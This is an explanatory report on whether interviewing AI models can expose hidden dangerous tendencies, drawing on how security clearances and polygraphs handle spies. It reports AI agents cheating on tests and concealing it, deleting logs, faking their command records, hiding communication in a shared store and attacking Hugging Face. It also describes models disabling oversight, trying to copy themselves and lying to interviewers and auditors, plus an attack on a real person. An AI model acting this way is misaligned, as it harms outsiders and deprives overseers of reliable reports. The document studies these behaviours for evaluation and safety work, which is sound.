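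In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon polygraphed several dozen people, including senior commanders, after details of American weapons stockpiles reached the press, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Two sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026) gives the number tested from the staff that supports the country's most senior officers. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that such tests can convey more certainty than they deserve.

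This was closer to an investigation of a known event than to routine screening, since few people had access to the details. But suppose exactly one of 50 people leaked them and all 50 pass the same test. Each person's chance of being the leaker stays at 2%, because a result everyone shares can't distinguish between them.

### What a model's denial or admission is worth

The odds rule applies to a model's answers as well. Call a model dangerous if it has the tendency an evaluator is looking for, and safe if it doesn't. Then

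odds of danger after a denial = odds before it × (share of dangerous models that deny / share of safe models that deny).

Post-training pushes models to deny harmful plans whether or not the denial is true. If all safe models and all dangerous ones deny, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a denial gives no evidence about which kind of model it came from. An evaluator would have been in roughly this position with GPT-4.1 in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the model never admitted to its hidden objective under direct questioning.

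An admission has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on how often safe models make false confessions. The percentages in these examples are invented.

| Dangerous models that admit | Safe models that admit | An admission multiplies the odds by | A denial multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the interview misses 19 out of 20 dangerous models, so a denial is almost no evidence that a model is safe. An admission is strong evidence of danger, because safe models hardly ever make one. If the evaluator initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 1%, an admission would raise it to about 34%. That is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model is dangerous. The Council similarly advised agencies to use failed polygraphs only to trigger further investigation,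 if at all. A developer can follow that advice more easily than an employer can, because investigating a safe model takes time and money but doesn't put a loyal employee under suspicion.

An evaluator must question many safe models to show that false confessions are rare. If the evaluator questions 20 and none confesses, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Even if 60% of dangerous models admit the tendency, an admission might then multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by only about 4. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe models without a single false confession. The rate also depends on how the evaluator asks. Models tend to apologise to annoyed users even when they have done nothing wrong, so an aggressive interview could produce more admissions but make each one less informative.

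### What is the base rate for a model?

The imaginary agency has a base rate of 10 spies in 10,000 employees. The corresponding figure for a newly trained model is much less clear. It could be the share of all models so far that turned out to have the tendency, but there are few advanced models, developers train them in different ways, and nobody knows how many had tendencies that went unnoticed. It could instead be the share of training runs of a certain kind that produce the tendency. Weckauff and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen on six kinds of bad material, and harmful behaviour appeared each time. A developer who finds such material in a model's training data should therefore start with much higher odds than one who has found nothing wrong, just as the police start with higher odds for a suspect than an employer does for a typical employee.

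Without a suitable set of past cases, evaluators have to use their judgement to estimate the base rate, and they should try several values to see whether their decision changes. They should not take the base rate from an experiment in which half the models have a hidden objective, because the experimenters chose that proportion.

For questions about past conduct, the base rate can be the share of tasks in which a model misbehaved, instead of the share of models that would misbehave. A developer can check logs to find how often a model deleted files without permission, and ask the model after each task whether it did so. This provides many cases with a known base rate, but it tests how accurately the model reports those deletions, not whether it would sabotage its replacement.

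### A thousand interviews with one model

An evaluator might try to make up for weak evidence by repeating the interview. In the last row of the table, each denial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95. If 1,000 denials were independent, they would multiply the odds by 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³, which would be near-certain proof of safety.

But the 1,000 interviews are with copies of one model, which share the same weights and any training that taught the model to deny the tendency. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models admit the tendency in every interview and the other 95% never do, while 0.1% of safe models falsely confess every time. After the first denial, the evaluator can predict the other 999, so a thousand denials have the same likelihood ratio as one, 0.95. The National Research Council describes a similar problem with polygraph examiners, who will agree more closely if they all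 follow the same faulty scoring instructions but won't be any more accurate.

Repeating an interview helps when a model's answer varies by chance. Suppose a dangerous model admits its dangerous tendency in 1% of interviews and a safe model falsely confesses to one in 0.1%. In 1,000 interviews, the dangerous model will almost certainly make at least one admission, but the safe model also has a 63% chance of making one. The evaluator should count the admissions, since the dangerous model will make about 10 on average and the safe one about 1. Repeated interviews can measure one model's rate of admission very precisely, but the evaluator has to question other models whose tendencies are already known to learn what rate to expect from a dangerous model or a safe one.

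## What does an interview add to a security clearance investigation?

An interview gives a security clearance investigator statements to check against records and other people's accounts. An interview alone does little to expose a spy who is willing to lie. Developers who question a model are in a similar position, but they also have records of how they trained it and what it has done.

### From questionnaire to clearance

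In the United States, vetting usually begins with a job offer that depends on its outcome. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the next steps. The applicant completes a detailed questionnaire about their past, and the agency checks their credit, citizenship and criminal history. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects more records and contacts references. If the position requires an interview, the investigator uses it to confirm what the applicant wrote and to ask about gaps and contradictions.

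An adjudicator at the agency, not the investigator, decides the case by reading the whole file and applying 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt and drug use. The interview's purpose is to add information to that file. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, tell applicants that nobody passes or fails the interview. Most agencies don't use a polygraph.

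### Why applicants admit things

An applicant who lists every job, debt and foreign contact has made dozens of claims, and a bank statement or a former colleague could contradict any of them. An omission from the form may be an oversight, but that excuse is much weaker if the investigator asks about the missing item directly and the applicant still denies it.

Lying is also risky in itself. Walsh and colleagues warn that applicants can be denied a clearance for leaving something out, whereas very few past events disqualify anyone automatically. Adjudicators consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, and they count truthful reporting in the applicant's favour.

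Under these rules, an applicant's reason to be honest depends on two probabilities. Suppose he took drugs some years ago. Let a be the chance that the agency refuses him if he admits it, and p the chance that investigators find out if he hides it. If discovery always leads to refusal, hiding it helps him only when p is smaller than a. With a at 10% and p at 25%, he is better off admitting it. The agency can encourage honesty by checking more records, which raises p, or by forgiving more of what people admit, which lowers a.

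A spy who confesses is certain to be denied clearance, so lying is the better choice unless the lie is certain to be discovered. The rules that encourage other applicants to admit old debts and drug use therefore give a spy no reason to confess.

Research for the Defense Department in the early 2000s examined which sources turn up damaging information. It led to "phased" reinvestigation, in which investigators talk to neighbours and personal references only if the questionnaire, the subject's interview or the records have already raised a concern. This suggests that neighbours and friends rarely reveal a problem that the other sources miss. But such research can count only the problems investigators found, so it can't show how often every source missed a spy.

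### Aldrich Ames and the unexplained money

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. At least ten of the agents he betrayed were later executed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, according to 1994 inquiries by the Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA's inspector general.

In the 1986 test, Ames reacted slightly when he was asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that recruitment was part of his work and that he was worried about being approached in Rome, where the CIA was about to send him. The examiner accepted this. Before the test, Ames had asked his Soviet handlers for advice, and they had told him to sleep well, be friendly to the examiner and stay calm.

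Financial records held better evidence. In 1989, Ames bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that November. A CIA investigator confirmed there was no mortgage and found several large cash transactions, but left for a two-month training course, and the inquiry stalled. Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. When he took the 1991 test, the examiners did not have complete information about his finances.

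In 1992, a CIA officer compared the dates of Ames's bank deposits with those of his authorised meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that several large deposits had come within days of a meeting. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Ames's story about his wife's family gave investigators a specific claim they could have tested against bank transfers, which a denial of espionage did not. By the end of 1990, the CIA had a colleague's warning, the property records and Ames's explanation, but the examiners questioned him before anyone had properly put this information together.

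Ana Montes, who analysed Cuban affairs for the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Latin America. She took little money for it, so better financial checks would not have exposed her. In 1996, after a colleague reported suspicions about her, a security officer interviewed her. She gave false answers, but the officer had no unexplained purchases or deposits to ask about and closed the matter. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

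### Spies who turn after they are hired

Montes had agreed to help Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. Ames had been at the CIA for more than 20 years before he sold any secrets, so even a perfect interview when he joined would not have identified him as a spy. Martin and Mercer (2025) state in the journal version of their paper, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, that most known insiders turned after joining, but they give no figures.

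If a fraction f of eventual spies already mean harm when they apply, and the entry interview catches a fraction s of those, it catches f × s of all eventual spies. If f is 20% and s is 50%, the interview catches 10%, and a perfect interview would catch only 20%. It is hard to know f because known cases leave out the spies nobody has found. People who join in order to spy may be especially careful, in which case f is higher than the known cases suggest.

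The United States used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five to ten years. It is now replacing these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which an automated system regularly checks databases covering areas such as foreign travel, credit and crime. Staff still complete a new questionnaire every five years and must report worrying conduct by themselves or their colleagues. Continuous vetting might have flagged Ames's cash transactions sooner, but somebody would still have had to follow them up.

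### What carries over to AI

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. Governance and culture support both.

They think none of the usual checks on job applicants transfers directly to AI, so they look for rough equivalents. A model card, a developer's description of a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. An organisation could ask what data a model was trained on, much as it would ask whether an applicant associates with criminals. The closest check on their list to an interview is personality testing, and they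 call the results so far patchy.

The analogy is weaker elsewhere. Martin and Mercer doubt that "benign intentions", one of their four dimensions of trustworthiness in people, applies clearly to AI. It is also unclear whether anyone can hold an AI system accountable, which matters because much of a clearance interview's effectiveness comes from the threat of losing a job or going to prison. Martin and Mercer discuss deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, not deterring the AI itself.

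They also wrote in 2025 that AI systems interact with their users but generally not with one another. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 showed that this is already out of date.

### A model's file

A developer could assemble a file on a model much as an investigator does on an applicant.

| In a clearance investigation | For a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and interview | The model's self-report | The model may not know the answer, or may deny it |
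| Education, past jobs and associates | Training data and records of what training rewarded | The effect on behaviour is hard to predict |
| Bank and police records | Logs of actions and past transcripts | Gaps and tampering |
| Colleagues and references | Reports from users, staff and monitoring models | Monitoring models may share the fault |
| Continuous vetting | Monitoring in use, and new tests after each change | Harm may come before anyone reads the alert |

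Training records can expose a problem that an interview misses. For example, Weckauff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on insecure code, which would appear in its training records, but the model still called itself aligned.

The file goes out of date when the model or its circumstances change. Further training alters the model, so earlier interviews and tests may no longer apply. New tools let the model do things it couldn't do when the evaluator questioned it, even if its weights stay the same. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees collect access rights as they change roles, and suggest that an AI insider could talk a manager into granting more. They also mention "prompt-rot", where well-meaning developers keep editing a deployed system's instructions until it behaves differently. Over a long task, a model may also read thousands of messages that nobody anticipated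 when they cleared it for use.

### Reconstructing an attack without a witness

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days.

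OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

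METR relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files copied from the agents' message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident.

The reasoning in the transcripts partly made up for this. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so it knew that Hugging Face was off limits. It wrote this before it had anyone to reassure, as it would have had in an interview. The agents worked hard to fake the record of their actions because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read it, but they showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning. That makes the reasoning more credible than a later explanation would have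 been, though it may still leave out some of what drove the behaviour.

The investigators also tested how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Two of those six came from one agent, whose record of writing them was lost when its working environment was reset to an earlier state. The agent later found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. If asked whether it wrote them, it could have honestly given the wrong answer.

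The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Some agents also deleted logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded them separately. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, concludes that developers should treat a model's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them, though he notes that current models still leave plenty of evidence.

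### When the colleagues join in

Clearance systems depend on colleagues to report what they see, as one did with Ames, but none of the OpenAI agents alerted a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought about doing so. Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical, but very few held back for that reason.

About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, more than 90% were taking part. Nobody had retrained the model in that time, but the agents had read about a new opportunity and seen others pursuing it. That kind of change would be hard to reproduce in an interview before deployment.

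There had been earlier signs. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 4 July, agents overloaded the software store and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy, which wiped the old messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. This did not remove the agents' tendency to build message boards, and they were exchanging messages again by the next day. METR's remit did not include judging OpenAI's response.

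It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The first question is about disposition, and a log of past actions can't settle it. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

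### Models as analysts

Answers from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did matter to the investigation. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had the model do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught no outright lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any. They checked what they could by hand and concluded that they understood this incident less well than simpler ones. This was a sensible way to use a model's statements, because a person could read the transcript passage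 behind each claim.

The second METR report drew on much less evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer doesn't want. It bases this on the models' limited ability to act covertly, experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones, its alignment assessment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, so they had the developer's summary of the file and did not question the models.

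Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A security officer might reason similarly about an employee whose loyalty is uncertain but who has no access to anything valuable. That reasoning no longer holds once the employee gets more access or the model becomes more capable.

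Anthropic also included its model Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is separate from the eight claims that make up the argument. An endorsement from Claude would be weak evidence, like a routine denial of danger, but a specific criticism could be useful because staff can check it without trusting the model. For example, they can check whether a test was too easy or a monitor misses certain actions.

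## What happens when a model has reason to deny?

In experiments where an honest answer would count against a model, the model usually denies what it has done. Investigators can still learn a good deal about the model, but mostly from its other behaviour.

### Confronting a model after it has misbehaved

In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal strongly. o1 then found clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. In some runs it secretly pursued the goal it had been given, and Apollo later confronted it about this. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports the results and counts both denials and false explanations as deception.

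| Misconduct | Runs in which o1 did it | o1 deceived the interviewer afterwards | The earlier o1-preview deceived the interviewer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off its oversight | 5% | 98% | 0% |
| Trying to copy itself elsewhere | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Secretly altering data | 19% | 99% | 71% |

The instruction to strongly pursue the goal doesn't explain the denials. Without it, o1 altered data in only 6% of runs, but it still deceived the interviewer in 95% of those runs. If o1 also always denied misconduct when it had done nothing wrong, a denial would multiply the odds of misconduct by about 0.99, which is almost no evidence.

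o1-preview admitted to switching off its oversight but usually lied about the data, so a model that confesses to one thing may still hide another. The figures for oversight and copying probably rest on few cases, because the models rarely did either. Apollo also couldn't read o1's private reasoning, only short summaries that it got from the model, so it is hard to tell how deliberate the false explanations were.

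Newer models seem to deceive less often, but they tend to stick to a lie once they have told it. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures would have led regulators to shut its organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and repeated the lie during the audit in 3% of all runs. When its instructions said that nothing except its goal mattered, it reported a false value in 21% of runs and repeated the lie in 18% of all runs, so it kept up about six in seven of its lies.

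Coding agents often leave misconduct out of their reports when nobody asks about it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. They recognised the conflict in their private reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers asked it about similar dilemmas beforehand.

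The cheating may have come partly from unclear instructions, because adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority eliminated it in all 280 further attempts. Unclear instructions are less of an excuse for failing to disclose the cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning tasks, where the agent identified the shortcut it had used but presented it as a successful strategy in 42.7% of 681 runs with reward hacking.

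Training can apparently reduce this kind of dishonesty greatly. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, reports Anthropic's figures on how often models wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions. The rate fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

### Building models that conceal

To test whether questioning works, researchers need a model whose hidden tendencies they already know. They rarely find one, so they train one and call it a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. They also have to train it to conceal those tendencies, because every method of questioning would look successful if the model admitted them as soon as anyone asked.

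*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had discovered the behaviour in the model.

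Before anyone had taught the models to hide their behaviour, all the document-trained models frequently admitted it when asked, but most of the conversation-trained models did not do so reliably. This is probably because the documents described the behaviour in words, while the conversation-trained models had to work out a description themselves. Betley and colleagues' models described habits that their training never named, but those habits were simpler, such as preferring a gamble.

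The researchers then had another model press for admissions, and rewrote the replies to remove any admissions. The first method of training against admission used the rewritten replies as examples to follow, and the second also used the original admissions as examples to avoid. Both methods made admissions much rarer, and the second worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing admissions produced the 56 models.

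### Finding the behaviour without an admission

Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model 16 times. The agent didn't know what it was looking for, but made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, although the models rarely confessed.

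The agent succeeded because some of the behaviours appear in ordinary answers. A model that flatters everyone will flatter the investigator too, whatever it says about itself. The agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It recognised a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64, because that habit is easier to see over several turns of conversation.

Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. One type of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who didn't claim to work at Anthropic would see nothing unusual. The agent rarely found this behaviour until the researchers gave it a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of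 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A tendency to sabotage work under threat of replacement would be more like this behaviour than like flattery, because ordinary conversations contain no such threat.

The best aid raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. It had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, while a second model supplied many varied openings. Nearly all the benefit came from the document-trained models, where success reached 86.6% with the weaker training against admission and 82.6% with the stronger, so the conversation-trained models must have averaged only about 31%. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no aid raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation, and most lowered it.

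A model that continues plain text may reproduce the kind of document it learned from, which would explain why this aid worked so well on document-trained models. A real model that developed a dangerous tendency through rewards would have no such documents to reproduce, so it might be more like the conversation-trained models. Nobody knows which kind of model organism better represents real models.

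More admissions did not always help. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often made false confessions that led it to investigate the wrong behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that even an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly said yes to 3 of 11 questions about deliberate underperformance.

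Model organisms may also be easier to investigate than real cases. Narrow training changes a small part of a model in a way that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a tendency that emerged gradually might leave traces spread more widely through the model. Critics also doubt whether some model organisms believe what they are supposed to be hiding.

### Concealment that the experimenters did not build

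Chinese developers train many of their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used such models to study concealment that the researchers had not created themselves. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions whose answers contained more than 1,500 known facts. The models often gave false answers but occasionally correct ones, which suggests that they had the information.

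The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model's answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from the smaller model at first, and 73% after training it on honest answers about unrelated topics. The training data contained none of the hidden facts, so they must have come from the model. Methods that needed no retraining, such as filling the earlier part of the conversation with truthful answers, also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

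Some of these methods may weaken the habit of hiding without making the model more honest in general. For instance, filling the conversation with random exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also noticeably increased honesty. The difference may not matter to an evaluator who only wants the information, but it matters to a developer who hopes the model will stay honest afterwards.

The results also depended on how the researchers asked about a false answer. When they showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable. The larger model wrongly flagged more of its truthful answers, and the smaller one reported inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

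The models in this study learned to conceal through ordinary commercial training, which makes the study more realistic than AuditBench in that respect. But it is further from the evaluator's problem, because the models concealed facts about the world that appear in many texts. A model may never have read anything about its own tendency to sabotage tasks, so better questioning may have nothing to recover.

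### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

An accurate answer can also mislead an evaluator. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project owned by a real person outside the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure this person into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it treated the people it targeted as simulated.

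*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that recreated the situation. The researchers took a summary of the model's work and added facts showing that the project's owner was real and was not involved in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the owner and the limits of the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run they observed. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

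Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who took the models' sound judgement as a sign of restraint would have been badly wrong. The models didn't mispredict their own behaviour, though, because the researchers hadn't asked them whether they would attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training against harmful conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about training that they needed to check this.

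The researchers also found that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it carry on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the owner was simulated. A model that reasons like this may give a reassuring answer sincerely, which makes it hard to tell concealment from error.

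### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all of this evidence. An interview about sabotage is easy to recognise as a test because few ordinary users ask about it, and many behavioural tests are recognisable too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The best score in a similar 2025 test, which used different transcripts, was 0.83.

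These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when someone raises the possibility that it is one. Models probably notice less when unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly, which the researchers didn't check.

Without prompting, GPT-5 reasoned that it was in a test of its alignment in 14% of Apollo's samples. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs in a larger set of simulated hacking exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that it was a test of alignment. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have suspected a test without writing this down. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 does not always put such awareness into words. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne unofficially summarises the company's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and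 says that the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts.

Some models change their behaviour more than others when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing this awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested that way. Once Apollo compared GPT-5's runs within the same test, it found no consistent link between the model saying it suspected a test and behaving honestly.

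The uncertainty has already affected what developers can report. Anthropic said it withheld full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised them as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to show how the model behaves in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In the larger set of hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The later Anthropic models were also much better at recognising the exercise as an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

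Suppose a model sabotages 20% of its tasks when it believes nobody is testing it, and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will observe sabotage in only 10% × 20% = 2% of them. In an interview, the model says it would never sabotage a task. Compared with the test results, this answer appears to be wrong by only 2 percentage points, but the true error is 20. The answer closely matches the model's test behaviour because the model was responding to an examiner in both cases. Employee integrity tests have a similar problem when researchers check them against employees' own reports of theft.

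Awareness of being tested can also make misconduct more likely, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of the hacking exercises, and in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that the model sometimes based such claims on nonexistent flaws in the simulation. Mythos 5 had also said that a target was simulated when it was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when a model says that its targets are simulated.

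## Can a lie detector show whether a model's denial is true?

No current detector can show that a model's denial is true. Detors do fairly well when someone has told the model to lie, but much worse when training has given it a secret and taught it to deny having one. Tests for recognition, rather than dishonesty, can show that a model knows a fact it claims not to know, but they are hard to apply to questions about what a model would do.

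### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other color. The training may have changed that belief, or it may only have taught the model to answer "green" automatically when asked about the sky.

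The same doubt applies to models with hidden behaviours, because a model that flatters users and denies it may not know that it flatters them. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. AuditBench, for instance, tested how its models behaved but not what they believed about themselves.

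Even a perfect lie detector would show only that a model believes its denial, not that the denial is true. The Qwen models that called themselves aligned after training on bad security advice might have passed such a test.

Cooney and colleagues needed models that do lie, so they trained 13 model organisms from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Some invent academic citations about AI safety, some deliberately get maths questions wrong when the question is in English, some assume the user is a woman, and some assume the user is a man. Each model discusses its secret in its private reasoning and denies it in its reply. The researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the belief.

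The models also acted on the belief in tasks unlike those in training. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, a model that believed its user was a woman chose the feminine forms. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. Even below 100%, these rates are reasonable evidence of a belief, because a model can often complete such a task without using it.

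### Four detectors

A reasoning judge is a second language model that reads the conversation, including the first model's private reasoning, and rates its confidence that the first model lied. Cooney and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge and did not show it any instructions to lie that the first model had received.

An answer probe reads the model's internal activity while the model answers. Apollo Research developed this one by recording a model's activity as it stated facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then training a classifier to tell the two conditions apart.

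For the new follow-up probe, the researchers told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie, and asked them which country a famous city is in. They then asked, "did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the model's activity at the point where it answers yes or no. Honest models and models that stick to the lie both answer no, so the probe can't separate them by the answer alone.

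The last detector uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. A classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" for each question. The method needs only these probabilities, not access to the model's internal activity.

### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested the detectors on instructed lies, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. They wrote 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for example through role-play, pressure or a direct order. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable of the 31 models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The judge's trend probably arises in part because several of the weaker models write no private reasoning. The judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 on one of these, Llama 3.3 70B.

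The detectors other than the judge did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives balanced accuracy, with medians in the first and last columns.

| Detector | Instructed lies about trivia | Gender secret given as an instruction | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | 0.95 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
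| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

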